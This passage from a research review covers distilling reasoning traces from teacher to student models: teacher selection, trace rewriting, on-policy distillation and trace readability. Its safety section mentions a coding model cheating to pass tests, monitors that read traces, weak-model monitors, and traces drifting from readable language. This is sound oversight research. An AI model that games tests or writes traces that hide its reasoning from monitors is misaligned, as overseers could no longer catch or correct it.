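RSR also works for choosing a teacher before generating a full dataset. The team calculated it on only 200 traces from each of six teachers, leaving out consistently good ones such as QwQ-32B to make the task harder. Choosing the teacher with the lowest RSR for each student gave an average student score of 48.8, compared with 49.4 for the best possible choices and 44.4 for choosing by lowest surprisal. But Qwen3-30B had the lowest RSR for all five students and was the best choice for three of them, so the test doesn't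 show that RSR can match different students with different teachers.

### Which sentences come from the teacher?

A trained student may write like its teacher on new problems or fall back on its old habits. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, tested this on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond with three public distilled models. They fed each distilled model's answers back into that model, its teacher and the student as it was before training. They then compared the probability that each of the three gave to every sentence, using the geometric mean over its tokens. This sorts the sentences into four groups:

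- **Shared:** all three models give the sentence a similar probability.
- **Teacher:** the teacher gives it a clearly higher probability than the original student does.
- **Student:** the original student gives it a clearly higher probability than the teacher does.
- **Boosted:** the teacher and the original student roughly agree, but the distilled model gives it a different probability, usually a higher one.

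Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the text on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the model analyses the question and plans its approach. In the two smaller models (7 and 8 billion parameters), correct answers contained more teacher sentences and fewer boosted sentences than incorrect ones. Distillation had apparently strengthened some unhelpful habits the students already had. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) also links teacher sentences with correct answers.

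This link doesn't prove that teacher sentences cause correct answers, since a student may imitate its teacher more closely on easy problems. To test whether they do, Liu and colleagues took several traces from one teacher for each problem and trained the student on the trace with the most teacher sentences. Across four teacher-student pairs, this raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points compared with choosing traces at random. Choosing the traces most probable under the student had effects ranging from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.1.

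Some of the benefit came from length, because a longer trace usually has more sentences of every kind. In one of the four combinations, choosing traces at random gave an average of 56.2, choosing the longest gave 57.9, and choosing those with the most teacher sentences gave 58.7. Length therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain over random choice. The rest supports the idea behind RSR that students need some text they would not have written themselves.

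### Why do gpt-oss traces fail in one study and succeed in another?

In the 55 pairings, gpt-oss-120B was among the worst teachers. But in Griot and colleagues' experiments, its original traces matched or beat those of Qwen3.5-397B for every student. The students' model family does not explain the difference, since both studies used Llama and Qwen students.

Griot and colleagues used easier, mostly multiple-choice tests, so terse traces were less of a handicap. Their output limit probably explains some of gpt-oss-120B's lead with the two weakest students, but not why the 9-billion-parameter student learned just as much from it.

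The amount of data may matter too. Griot and colleagues trained each student once on about 280,000 different traces, while Yang and colleagues repeated 5,000 traces eight to ten times. An unfamiliar style may be less of a problem when a student sees many more examples of it. Nobody has tested this directly. A simple test would be to train the same student on 5,000, 50,000 and 250,000 gpt-oss traces and compare the results on both kinds of question.

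A second conflict is harder to explain because both experiments used the same traces. *LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reused the public pool from the 55 pairings and trained Qwen2.5-7B on each teacher's traces separately. On AMC problems, the student scored above 65% with either gpt-oss model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus or QwQ-32B as the teacher, and below 55% with Magistral-Small or Nemotron-Super. Three of the four best teachers in *LARK* were the three worst for this student in the original experiment.

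Yu and colleagues made five passes over the data at half the learning rate and counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right. This scoring rule should give higher scores than averaging single attempts, but theirs were lower. With one trace per problem selected by RSR, their student solved 67.3% of MATH500, compared with an average of 86.6% per attempt in the original study. Something in the training or testing evidently held their students back. If many long answers were cut off at the output limit, teachers with short traces would have a large advantage. Counting the answers that reached the limit would show whether this happened.

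The same study proposes its own selection score, also called LARK, which estimates how quickly the student's loss L would fall during training. It is based on the squared size of the gradient divided by the loss:

ρ = ‖∇L‖² / L

The score can be estimated from the student's predictions without computing the gradient. It tends to be high when the student gives too much probability to a few wrong tokens, an error that training can easily correct. With one trace per problem, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 58.0% on four tests with LARK, 50.9% with RSR and 48.4% with random selection. Because the low scores are unexplained, LARK's lead needs to be confirmed under the original settings.

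### What RSR does not explain

Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus was the worst teacher for all five students, yet it had a better RSR than both gpt-oss models for each student. Something other than the rank and surprisal of its tokens must make its traces poor training data. The traces may leave out steps needed to follow the reasoning, which RSR doesn't measure.

Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no theory that explains the ratio. They motivate it with a simulation in which the student has a common and a less common style of writing, and text in the less common style gets the lowest ratio. But they assume that this text teaches best, so the simulation cannot confirm it. A stronger test would be to rewrite a trace so that its ratio changes while its reasoning stays the same.

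### Does RSR work outside mathematics?

Most of the existing evidence comes from students trained on mathematics and then tested on something else. Yang and colleagues tested five such students on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. The average score was 40.4% with traces selected by RSR, 36.6% with those a language model judged best and 35.3% with random ones. Qwen2.5-3B gained the most, rising from 22.2% with random selection to 31.3% with RSR. Guessing would give 25%, so part of that gain may come from producing more readable answers. Without this student, RSR's average lead over random selection is about 4 points.

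Yu and colleagues got the opposite result on GPQA Diamond. With three traces per problem, all three of their students did worse with RSR than with random selection. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 56.7% with RSR and 59.8% with random selection. However, guessing among four options five times would produce at least one right answer 76% of the time. Scores below that are more likely to reflect missing or repeated answers than knowledge of science.

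Liu and colleagues did train on science questions, using traces from gpt-oss-120B, but they selected the traces by counting teacher sentences. Their student, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 42.9% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 39.9% with random selection, a difference of about six questions.

On some tasks, a better teacher produces a better student. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters to summarise and classify text. The student of a reasoning teacher scored 75.1 on summary quality, while the student of a non-reasoning teacher of the same size scored 56.9, a gap almost as large as the one between the teachers. But a student trained on another data source was best at classification, and the non-reasoning teacher's student stayed closest to the source text when that text was short.

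RSR remains untested on newly written traces for programming, medicine or everyday reasoning. The traces from Griot and colleagues would be a good test, because they cover several subjects and the students' scores are already known. If gpt-oss-120B has a higher RSR than Qwen3.5-397B there too, choosing by RSR would mean rejecting the teacher that did at least as well for every student.

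## Does it help to rewrite traces for the student, or to let the student write them?

Both can help, but they usually improve on a strong teacher's raw traces by only a few points. Rewriting works best when it repairs faulty traces and leaves the good ones alone. Letting the student write the traces teaches it to continue from its own mistakes, but takes far more computation. The student also learns little new this way unless a teacher or a known solution supplies the ideas it lacks.

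### Teachers that learn to explain

Reasoning models learn to solve problems, and nothing in that training rewards text that another model can learn from. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a teacher to explain instead. It receives a question together with the correct solution and writes the reasoning that connects them. A student model then reads the question and the explanation, and a program calculates the teacher's reward:

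reward = r(solution) − λ r(surprise)

The first term is the average log-probability that the student gives to the tokens of the solution after reading the explanation. The second is the divergence between the teacher's probabilities and those of a student that has not seen the solution, averaged over the tokens of the explanation. The weight λ balances them. Both terms also include the value for the worst single token, so that averaging does not hide a step the student cannot follow.

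With only the first term, the teacher could repeat the solution. In the "make 13" puzzle, an explanation that opens with "The answer is 2 × 3 + 7" makes the solution easy to predict. But a student that has seen only the question would assign that opening a low probability, so the second term penalises it.

The teacher started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems, and then wrote explanations for the same problems. The table compares these explanations with DeepSeek-R1 traces cleaned up by another model, using the average score on AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond.

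| Student and number of traces | No training | DeepSeek-R1 traces | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1,000 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 17,000 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 1,000 | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 17,000 | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

With all 17,000 traces, the lead on AIME is one problem for each student, so the results are safer to read as a tie or a small win. Even a tie is impressive for a teacher with about 1% of DeepSeek-R1's parameters, although this teacher was given the solutions.

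Much of the benefit may be possible without reinforcement learning. Before applying it, Cetin and colleagues had the teacher write 16 explanations per problem, ranked them by reward and trained a separate student on each rank. Students did better with higher-ranked explanations (a correlation above 0.89), and training on the top-ranked explanations alone gave 90% of the gain that students got from the DeepSeek-R1 traces.

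### The risk of showing the answer

A model that knows the answer can justify it without deriving it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this harms training. Qwen3-8B wrote traces for 935 mathematics problems, either without seeing the answer or after being given the answer and asked to reach it. The team kept only correct traces and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each set.

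The student scored 95.1% on MATH500 with the first kind of trace and 78.9% with the second. On AIME 2024 and 2025 it scored 71.7% and 44.4%. Length did not cause the gap, because the student still scored 95.0% with traces of the first kind after the team cut them to the length of the second.

Most of the harm came from how the instruction was worded. When the prompt showed the answer, two neutral instructions gave MATH500 scores of 93.7% and 94.3%, while asking the model to derive the answer before stating it gave 90.7%. Rejection sampling cannot filter out these traces because they all end with the correct answer. The surprise penalty used by Cetin and colleagues should discourage them, though neither study tests this directly.

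### Repairing a teacher's traces

Rewriting an existing trace takes fewer resources than training a teacher to explain. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for failed steps, those on a path that the trace later abandons, in 30,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces. It found some in 8,819 traces, and a small rewriting model revised only those. The rewriting model had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded text that the student could predict easily and that had little effect on the student's prediction of the answer. A rewrite that still contained a failed step received no reward.

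In the table, "mathematics" averages six tests, and "general" averages MMLU-Pro (without its mathematics questions) and ARC-Challenge, two broad multiple-choice tests.

| Student | Subject | No training | Raw traces | With repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 48.7 | 51.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 70.0 | 56.3 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 23.6 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
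| Llama-3.2-3B | General | 54.6 | 54.5 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Mathematics | 10.4 | 11.4 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | General | 28.5 | 27.5 | 31.0 |

The mathematics gain is small but reliable. It averaged 2.6 points over three training runs with the Qwen student and varied by only about 0.2. All the students are small, so the gain may not extend to larger ones. In the earlier experiment, removing wrong approaches helped only the smallest student.

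Mixing in text from what is essentially the student's own model was enough to prevent the forgetting, which explains the larger gain on general questions. In a control, Luo and colleagues replaced the 8,819 faulty traces with new ones from the rewriting model as it was before training. For the Qwen student, this model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That student scored 70.5% on general questions and 51.5% in mathematics, so the mathematics gain needed the trained rewriter.

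Rewriting more traces lowered the student's scores. When anywhere from a quarter to all of the traces were chosen at random and rewritten, the Qwen student scored at most 51.4% in mathematics and 52.7% on general questions. Tailoring the rewriter to the exact student mattered less. The Llama student with 3 billion parameters kept nearly two thirds of its mathematics gain over raw traces with a rewriter trained for the Qwen student.

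### Starting from the student's draft

In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) start with four drafts that the student writes for each question. The questions come with passages of text, and the student has to combine facts from several of them. A rewriting model then revises a correct draft, or repairs a wrong one with the answer as a guide. The team keeps the candidate that makes the correct answer most probable for an unchanged copy of the student.

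The team trained Qwen3-8B only on questions from MuSiQue. The other two tests measure transfer to new sets of questions.

| Training data | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| Student's correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| Student's best drafts, unedited | 55.2 | 57.7 | 55.0 |
| Rewritten without the draft | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
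| Revised and repaired drafts | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

On MuSiQue, the full method beats training on answers alone by only about two points. Its advantage is in transfer, where the student's draft matters most. When the rewriting model worked from the same passages without the draft, the 2WikiMultiHopQA score fell by 20 points. The student may learn more from a correction to its own reasoning than from an unrelated derivation.

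The method also did better than choosing traces by the Rank-Surprisal Ratio, which gave 56.8%, 62.4% and 60.0%. With Qwen3-4B as the student, however, selection by surprisal alone scored 63.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, slightly above the full method's 63.0%.

Repairing the traces with the correct answer did not cause the damage that Lee and colleagues found. This may be because the passages already contain the facts, so the repaired trace only has to connect them, without a long search. Lee and colleagues likewise found no penalty on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and science.

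### TraceForge and hidden traces

Some companies return only an answer or a short summary, so a developer has no trace to rewrite. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) generates a trace to fit the answer. Its generator, a Qwen model, learned to reconstruct Qwen3.8-Max's traces from the rest of each conversation, using 10,000 conversations. A second model learned to tell real traces from generated ones, and the generator then trained to produce traces that the second model would classify as real.

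The main test used 5,000 steps from programming tasks done by Anthropic's Fable 5, for which the real traces were available. One copy of Qwen3.5-9B-Base was trained on those traces, and another on generated traces with the same questions and answers. On two sets of short Python tasks, the copy trained on generated traces scored higher, with 68.3% against 64.6% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% against 52.4% on MBPP+.

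These leads of 3.7 and 7.1 points amount to 6 and 27 problems, from one training run each. The baseline student, trained on Fable 5's traces, was also unstable. It reached 66.5% on HumanEval+ early in training, fell to 33.5% and then recovered. If we compare each student's best checkpoint, the leads shrink to 1.8 and 2.1 points. Three general knowledge tests showed no clear difference.

Wang suspects that the generated traces are easier to learn from because they have the Qwen family's familiar style. But in the same paper, Qwen3.8-Max's own traces and answers, which also have that style, gave only 47.0% and 24.6%. The different answers may have caused the drop, but a familiar style clearly wasn't sufficient.

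Wang, an independent researcher, is the paper's only author, and its first page promotes a data service that returns such traces. An outside replication with several runs would be more useful than another benchmark. If the result holds, hiding traces protects a company less than it might expect, because others can build substitute traces from its answers alone.

### Training on the student's own traces

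*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for shortening the output of models that already reason at length. The researchers had one such model write a trace for each of 1,000 problems. They then gave growing portions of each trace to a related model that doesn't reason at length, and recorded how much it needed to reach the answer. They trained the long-reasoning model on only that portion, or on the full trace if the other model never reached the answer.

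In one comparison, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 after training on its own traces and 43.3% after training on DeepSeek-R1's. On HMMT 2025 the scores were 53.3% and 26.7%. The comparison has two problems that make its support for self-written traces weaker than the scores suggest.

The untrained model scored 73.3% on AIME 2025, so both kinds of training made it much worse there. The scores are also too noisy to compare the two sources. The same method scores 53.3% on HMMT 2025 in this comparison but 32.7% in the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem. That 20.6-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between the sources.

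The main results support a narrower conclusion, that training on the student's own traces shortened its output but only outside traces improved its accuracy. For a distilled DeepSeek student with 32 billion parameters, training on its own shortened traces cut the output by 27% and left average accuracy almost unchanged (51.6% before, 50.9% after). Training on 1,000 outside traces raised accuracy to 57.2% without shortening the output.

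### On-policy distillation, step by step

On-policy distillation also uses the student's text, but a teacher judges every token. One round works like this:

1. The student receives a question and writes an answer, including the reasoning.
2. The teacher reads the question and the student's text. It writes nothing, but gives its probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. A program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position, and adjusts the student to reduce the difference.
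4. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The usual measure is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. At one position, with student probabilities q(v) and teacher probabilities p(v) for each possible token v, it is

D = Σᵥ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

Suppose the student has just written "3 × 7 = 21, and 21 − 2 = 19" in the "make 13" puzzle. It gives a 60% probability to "So" as the next word, which would present 19 as the answer, and 40% to "Too", as in "Too big". The teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75, and training shifts probability from "So" to "Too". If the two models gave the same probabilities, the divergence would be zero.

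SFT is closely related to on-policy distillation. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that the SFT loss follows from the same kind of matching if the teacher writes the text and each token it samples stands in for its full set of probabilities. The important difference is who writes the text before each token. A competent teacher seldom writes a mistake like "2 × 3 = 5", so SFT gives the student little practice in continuing after one. At test time the student does make mistakes, and each one takes it further from anything it saw in training. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, so it gets practice in these situations.

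Zhao, Xin and colleagues (*Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, 2026) isolated this effect by changing which model wrote the training texts while keeping the loss and the number of updates the same. With texts of up to 4,096 tokens, a student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 3.6 points higher on average when it wrote them itself. With 128 tokens there was almost no difference, as we would expect if errors accumulate over a long text.

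The reverse divergence caused a different problem in the long runs, where the student's output grew almost to the limit of 8,192 tokens. Most of this growth was prevented by starting with short texts and lengthening them only while the student's predictions stayed varied. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, this approach raised the MATH500 score from 47.4% to 61.4% and cut the average answer to about 1,000 tokens.

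### The cost of letting the student write

*Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with on-policy distillation on the same 2,400 mathematics problems. It also tested a hybrid in which the student writes eight attempts per problem and a program checks the answers. When an attempt fails, a copy of the student that is given the teacher's trace identifies the tokens most responsible for the failure. The teacher was Qwen3-32B, and the scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

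| Student | No training | SFT | On-policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.2 | 60.6 | 60.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 44.4 | 40.8 | 42.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.8 | 30.0 | 38.6 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.8 | 9.2 | 13.1 | 13.6 |

For Qwen3-4B, training took 0.8 GPU-hours with SFT, 29.4 with on-policy distillation and 31.4 with the hybrid, not counting the time to generate the teacher's traces. On-policy distillation used 37 times as much GPU time as SFT and did no better for this student. It did clearly better than SFT for the two smallest students, which SFT harmed.

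On-policy distillation takes more compute than SFT for several reasons. According to *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026), each text requires one training update of the student, as in SFT, plus two passes through the student and one through the teacher. With a teacher eight times the student's size, this takes roughly four times the arithmetic of SFT on a text of the same length. The rest of the gap probably comes from longer texts and from generating them one token at a time, which uses the hardware inefficiently.

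Developers can use fewer resources to train a student to match a teacher's token probabilities. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) found that a Qwen teacher's 15 most probable tokens held at least 95% of the probability at 98% of positions. Students trained to match only those tokens did as well on MMLU-Pro as students trained to match the full distribution. Developers can also store and reuse these probabilities when the traces are fixed, but not in on-policy distillation, where the student writes new text each time.

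Chen and colleagues matched the problems and the number of updates, but not the computation. With 29 GPU-hours, SFT could have used many times more traces. Zhao and colleagues compared teacher-written and student-written text at equal computation, though only with 128-token texts, and training on the teacher's text reached a given accuracy with less computation. The students in the table could also already reason at length, so they had less to learn from SFT than base models, which have gained far more from it.

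### What the student cannot find

A student's own traces contain only approaches it already takes at least occasionally, and if it never solves a problem, rejection sampling leaves no traces of that problem to train on. Consistent with this, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH500 before training on its own correct traces and 95.1% after in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, though the test left little room to improve.

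Having the teacher score the student's text helps only partly. Suppose a problem needs an approach whose first token has a probability of 60% under the teacher and 0.1% under the student. The student will almost never write that token, so the teacher rarely scores what follows it. The reverse divergence also weights each token by the student's probability, which weakens the update on rare tokens. If both models put their remaining probability on one other token, an SFT update on a trace containing the rare token pushes it up more than 100 times as hard as a reverse-divergence update.

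New approaches therefore have to come from outside the student, but the student doesn't have to copy them. Qu and colleagues used hints from human solutions this way, and the hybrid method uses a teacher's trace similarly. Qwen3-4B scored 60.6% with reinforcement learning alone, 61.7% with the correct answer added, and 63.9% with the full trace added. Another option is to train in stages. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) first trains the student on 20,000 of the teacher's solutions, then has it write its own answers to 50,000 other problems.

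### Which method fits which student

For a base model that does not yet reason at length, SFT on a good teacher's traces is still the sensible first step, because it takes little compute and teaches the student approaches it lacks. If the student is small, it may also help to repair traces that contain failed steps, and to mix in some of the student's own text to protect its other skills.

Training a teacher to explain makes sense for a developer who has many problems with reliable solutions but no affordable model that can solve them. The developer should first try the cheaper option of generating several explanations per problem and keeping the one with the highest reward. Developers should never prompt the writer to justify a given answer.

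Once a student reasons at length, more SFT can easily make it worse, and on-policy methods become more attractive. They need many GPU-hours, and standard on-policy distillation also needs a teacher that uses the same tokens as the student and whose token probabilities are available. The hybrid needs only the teacher's text and a way to check answers. It improved all four students even when the teacher was a closed model that returned short solutions. By contrast, SFT on those solutions lowered the smallest student's score from 10.8% to 2.8%.

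Reinforcement learning may still be the better use of a large compute budget. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) finds that on-policy distillation from an outside teacher performs worse than reinforcement learning when both use the same amount of computation. The same study finds distillation clearly useful for combining specialist models. After reinforcement learning had produced a separate model for each subject, distilling them into one student added only 5.2% to the computation already used with two subjects, and 8.0% with four.

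## Can people follow the traces that teach best?

People find the traces that teach best hard to follow, according to the most direct comparison so far. Three of the four student models in that comparison learned most from DeepSeek-R1's long traces, which readers rated lowest for clarity. But the readers only gave their opinions, and only on traces for simple questions. Nobody seems to have tested whether people can find mistakes in the traces that teach best. Weaker language models can also check a stronger model's reasoning, and they often make good use of long traces.

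### Why readability matters for safety

Developers read traces to catch problems that the final answer does not reveal. For example, a programming model might cheat to pass its tests and mention the trick in its trace. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which monitors caught more of this cheating when they could read the trace than when they saw only the model's actions and output.

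A training method that raises accuracy but makes the student's traces unreadable therefore has a drawback that benchmark scores don't measure. Puduppully and colleagues found that correct answers can follow invalid reasoning, so accuracy alone is not enough reassurance.

### One question, four kinds of trace

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, used CoTemp QA, the set of questions about overlapping periods. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen students, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four kinds of trace:

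- DeepSeek-R1 traces that ended with the correct answer
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the question, trace and answer
- algorithmic traces, the correct rule-based traces from the team's other experiments on these questions.

R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B, and algorithmic traces gave the lowest. The team then recruited 25 people for each kind of trace. Each person read five questions with their answers and traces, rated statements about each trace from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and finally rated how demanding the work was.

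| Statement or question | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It is consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
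| How frustrated were you? | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The team concludes that developers should train on whichever traces work best and write explanations for users separately.

### How far to trust the ratings

The task is narrow, and the reporting is careless. The abstract lists 100 participants, but the introduction lists 125. The paper calls the ratings medians, but the median of 25 whole-number ratings cannot be 4.65, so they are probably averages. An appendix reports no significant difference in mental demand between R1 traces and summaries, which is odd given the 1.8-point gap.

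The training comparison has problems too. The program cut each example at 1,024 tokens, including the passage and question, so long R1 traces may have lost their endings. This would have hurt R1 traces most, but they still produced the best results. The algorithmic traces don't represent readable traces in general well, because three of these students did better on this task when trained on answers alone than on those traces. Summaries make a fairer comparison, since readers liked them nearly as much as the algorithmic traces and students learned more from them.

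A highly rated trace may lack what a supervisor needs. In one example from Bhambri and colleagues' *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, R1 had to identify the position that the politician Gilbert Collard held while he was a member of the European Parliament. In a trace of about 300 words, R1 finds two possible answers, member of the National Rally party and general secretary of that party, and picks the second because it is an active leadership role. It also dismisses some of the supplied facts, such as a job as an Anglican bishop, as probable errors.

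The algorithmic trace gives only the relation "during" and the dates of the general secretary post. It is easier to read, but a supervisor would not learn from it that the model had guessed between two answers or set aside facts it was given. The summary mentions the choice between answers but not the facts the model set aside.

Readers who look for mistakes struggle with long traces. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants complained of length and repetition, and several could not connect premises to conclusions when a trace corrected itself or branched. These features are common in the long traces that teach well. But better presentation can help. *ReTrace* (Felder and Miller, 2025) turned traces into interactive diagrams, which users understood more accurately and with less effort than the raw text.

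### Can weaker models follow the traces?

A developer may use a small, cheap model to monitor a stronger one. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether weak models can use 84,396 traces from 12 reasoning models. They gave two small models longer and longer openings of a trace, asked them to finish the problem each time, and averaged the accuracy over all lengths to get a score called transfer utility. A trace scores well if even its early steps help the weak model.

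Seven of the 12 models were also teachers in the 55 teacher-student pairings from an earlier section. The last column averages the scores of the five students in that experiment.

| Model | Own accuracy (%) | Transfer rank out of 12 | Average student score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 47.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 4 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 6 | 50.4 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76 | 9 | 40.6 |
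| gpt-oss-120B | 81 | 11 | 38.7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 12 | 44.4 |

The four best teachers are also the four whose traces helped weak models most. Length explains part of this, because longer traces tend to score higher on transfer (correlation of 0.68) and also made better training data in the pairings. The two experiments may not have used the same versions of every model.

Roytburg and colleagues emphasise that more accurate models tended to score lower on transfer, with a correlation of −0.39. That result needs some caution because the test settings may have held some models back. QwQ-32B scored only 51% here but 85% on the competition mathematics in the pairings.

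The team also used weak models as monitors that judged whether a trace was correct. They scored the monitors with F1, which combines the share of flagged traces that are wrong with the share of wrong traces that the monitor flags. A perfect monitor scores 1. On mathematics problems that most of the reasoning models failed, F1 was 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 0.47 for gpt-oss-120B's. A weak model can check a trace's arithmetic but not a scientific fact it doesn't know, and on graduate-level science questions, transfer utility did not predict monitoring success once the team accounted for length.

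In mathematics, traces that teach well may also be easier for a model to monitor, even if people dislike reading them. The study had no human readers, so it did not test whether the same traces help people find errors.

### Fine-tuning can remove the trace

A student can also stop writing traces. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate trace. They counted a trace as valid if it was complete, not empty and clearly separate from the answer, even if its reasoning was wrong.

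After three passes, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B wrote no valid traces for chemistry questions, even though their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. The problem also spread to other subjects. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace for only 60% of questions. It answered 80% of all the questions correctly, and 98% of those with a valid trace.

SFT itself causes the collapse, because it teaches the student whatever pattern the training text contains, including a missing or empty trace. Small formatting choices had large effects. A distilled Llama student still produced valid traces for 71% of chemistry questions when the training text contained an empty trace, but for none when the training text omitted the trace.

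One remedy is to exclude the empty trace from the loss so that training does not reward it. This preserved many more traces in most of the models. Adding traces from GPT-5-mini worked even better for the Llama student, which wrote valid traces nearly every time. But with the same remedy, Olmo-3-7B wrote valid traces for only 22% of the mathematics questions, because it often failed to complete them. These results come from two training runs and 256 questions per test, but the collapse to zero is too large to be noise.

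### Does training for accuracy make traces harder to read?

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer puts no direct pressure on the trace to stay readable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, formalise the difference from SFT. For a question x, let P be the distribution of traces and answers in human language and π the model's distribution. They define language drift as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over questions:

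drift(π) = Eₓ [ D(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)) ]

Drift provably has a finite upper limit under SFT, because the training text stays fixed, but no limit under reinforcement learning. The SFT limit can still be high, because if a teacher's traces are already strange, SFT trains the student to write like them.

To test the theory, they trained three small base models on grade-school mathematics with each method. They then gave other models part of each trace, without the question, and had them predict the answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, these predictions were less accurate on traces from students trained with reinforcement learning, even among students of similar accuracy. The results differed little for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems.

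Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the best possible reward. This is weaker evidence of a conflict between readability and accuracy than it sounds, because their definition of drift covers answers as well as traces. A model that becomes more certain of the right answer can "drift" while its traces stay in plain English, and they acknowledge that the drift in this proof can come entirely from the answers. DeepSeek found more concrete evidence of a conflict when it trained R1. R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. This made R1's traces more readable but reduced its performance.

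Training may have only a small effect on how legible ordinary traces are. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for correctness alone lowered legibility, as scored by a model judge, by 2.1 points, while training for faithful reasoning raised it by 1.5.

Developers can also train a model to write more informative traces. Fu and colleagues had a model write traces describing how a hint or other added information affected its answer, then fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. This method and two related ones generally made it easier for monitors to detect the added information's influence. The size of the benefit is uncertain because a model might have given the same answer without the hint. On one task, the score rose by 12.5 points under the most generous assumption about such cases and fell by 6.2 points under the least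 generous.

### Should readers look for meaning in a trace?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that traces should not be optimized for people to follow. Training usually rewards the answer, so any readable reasoning in the trace may be accidental. They also worry about false trust. In a study by their own group, people who could not check an answer were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw a trace or its summary. They recommend checking solutions directly and optimizing traces only for accuracy, even if the traces no longer look like language.

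Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, explain how a trace could be useful without meaning what it appears to mean. They imagine someone who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The notes need to make sense only to that person. A program could likewise calculate 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but write each number with 10 added, so a reader would misread every number. But Levy and colleagues leave open whether training on human text encourages models to use words in their ordinary sense.

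In a 2025 paper, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called readable traces "a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety" and urged developers to preserve them. A trace can support their case without being a full explanation, as long as it contains enough evidence for a monitor to notice a problem. Checking the solution is a good substitute for reading the trace when the task is a maze or an equation, but it may not expose a program that passes its tests by cheating.

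### What the evidence from students decides

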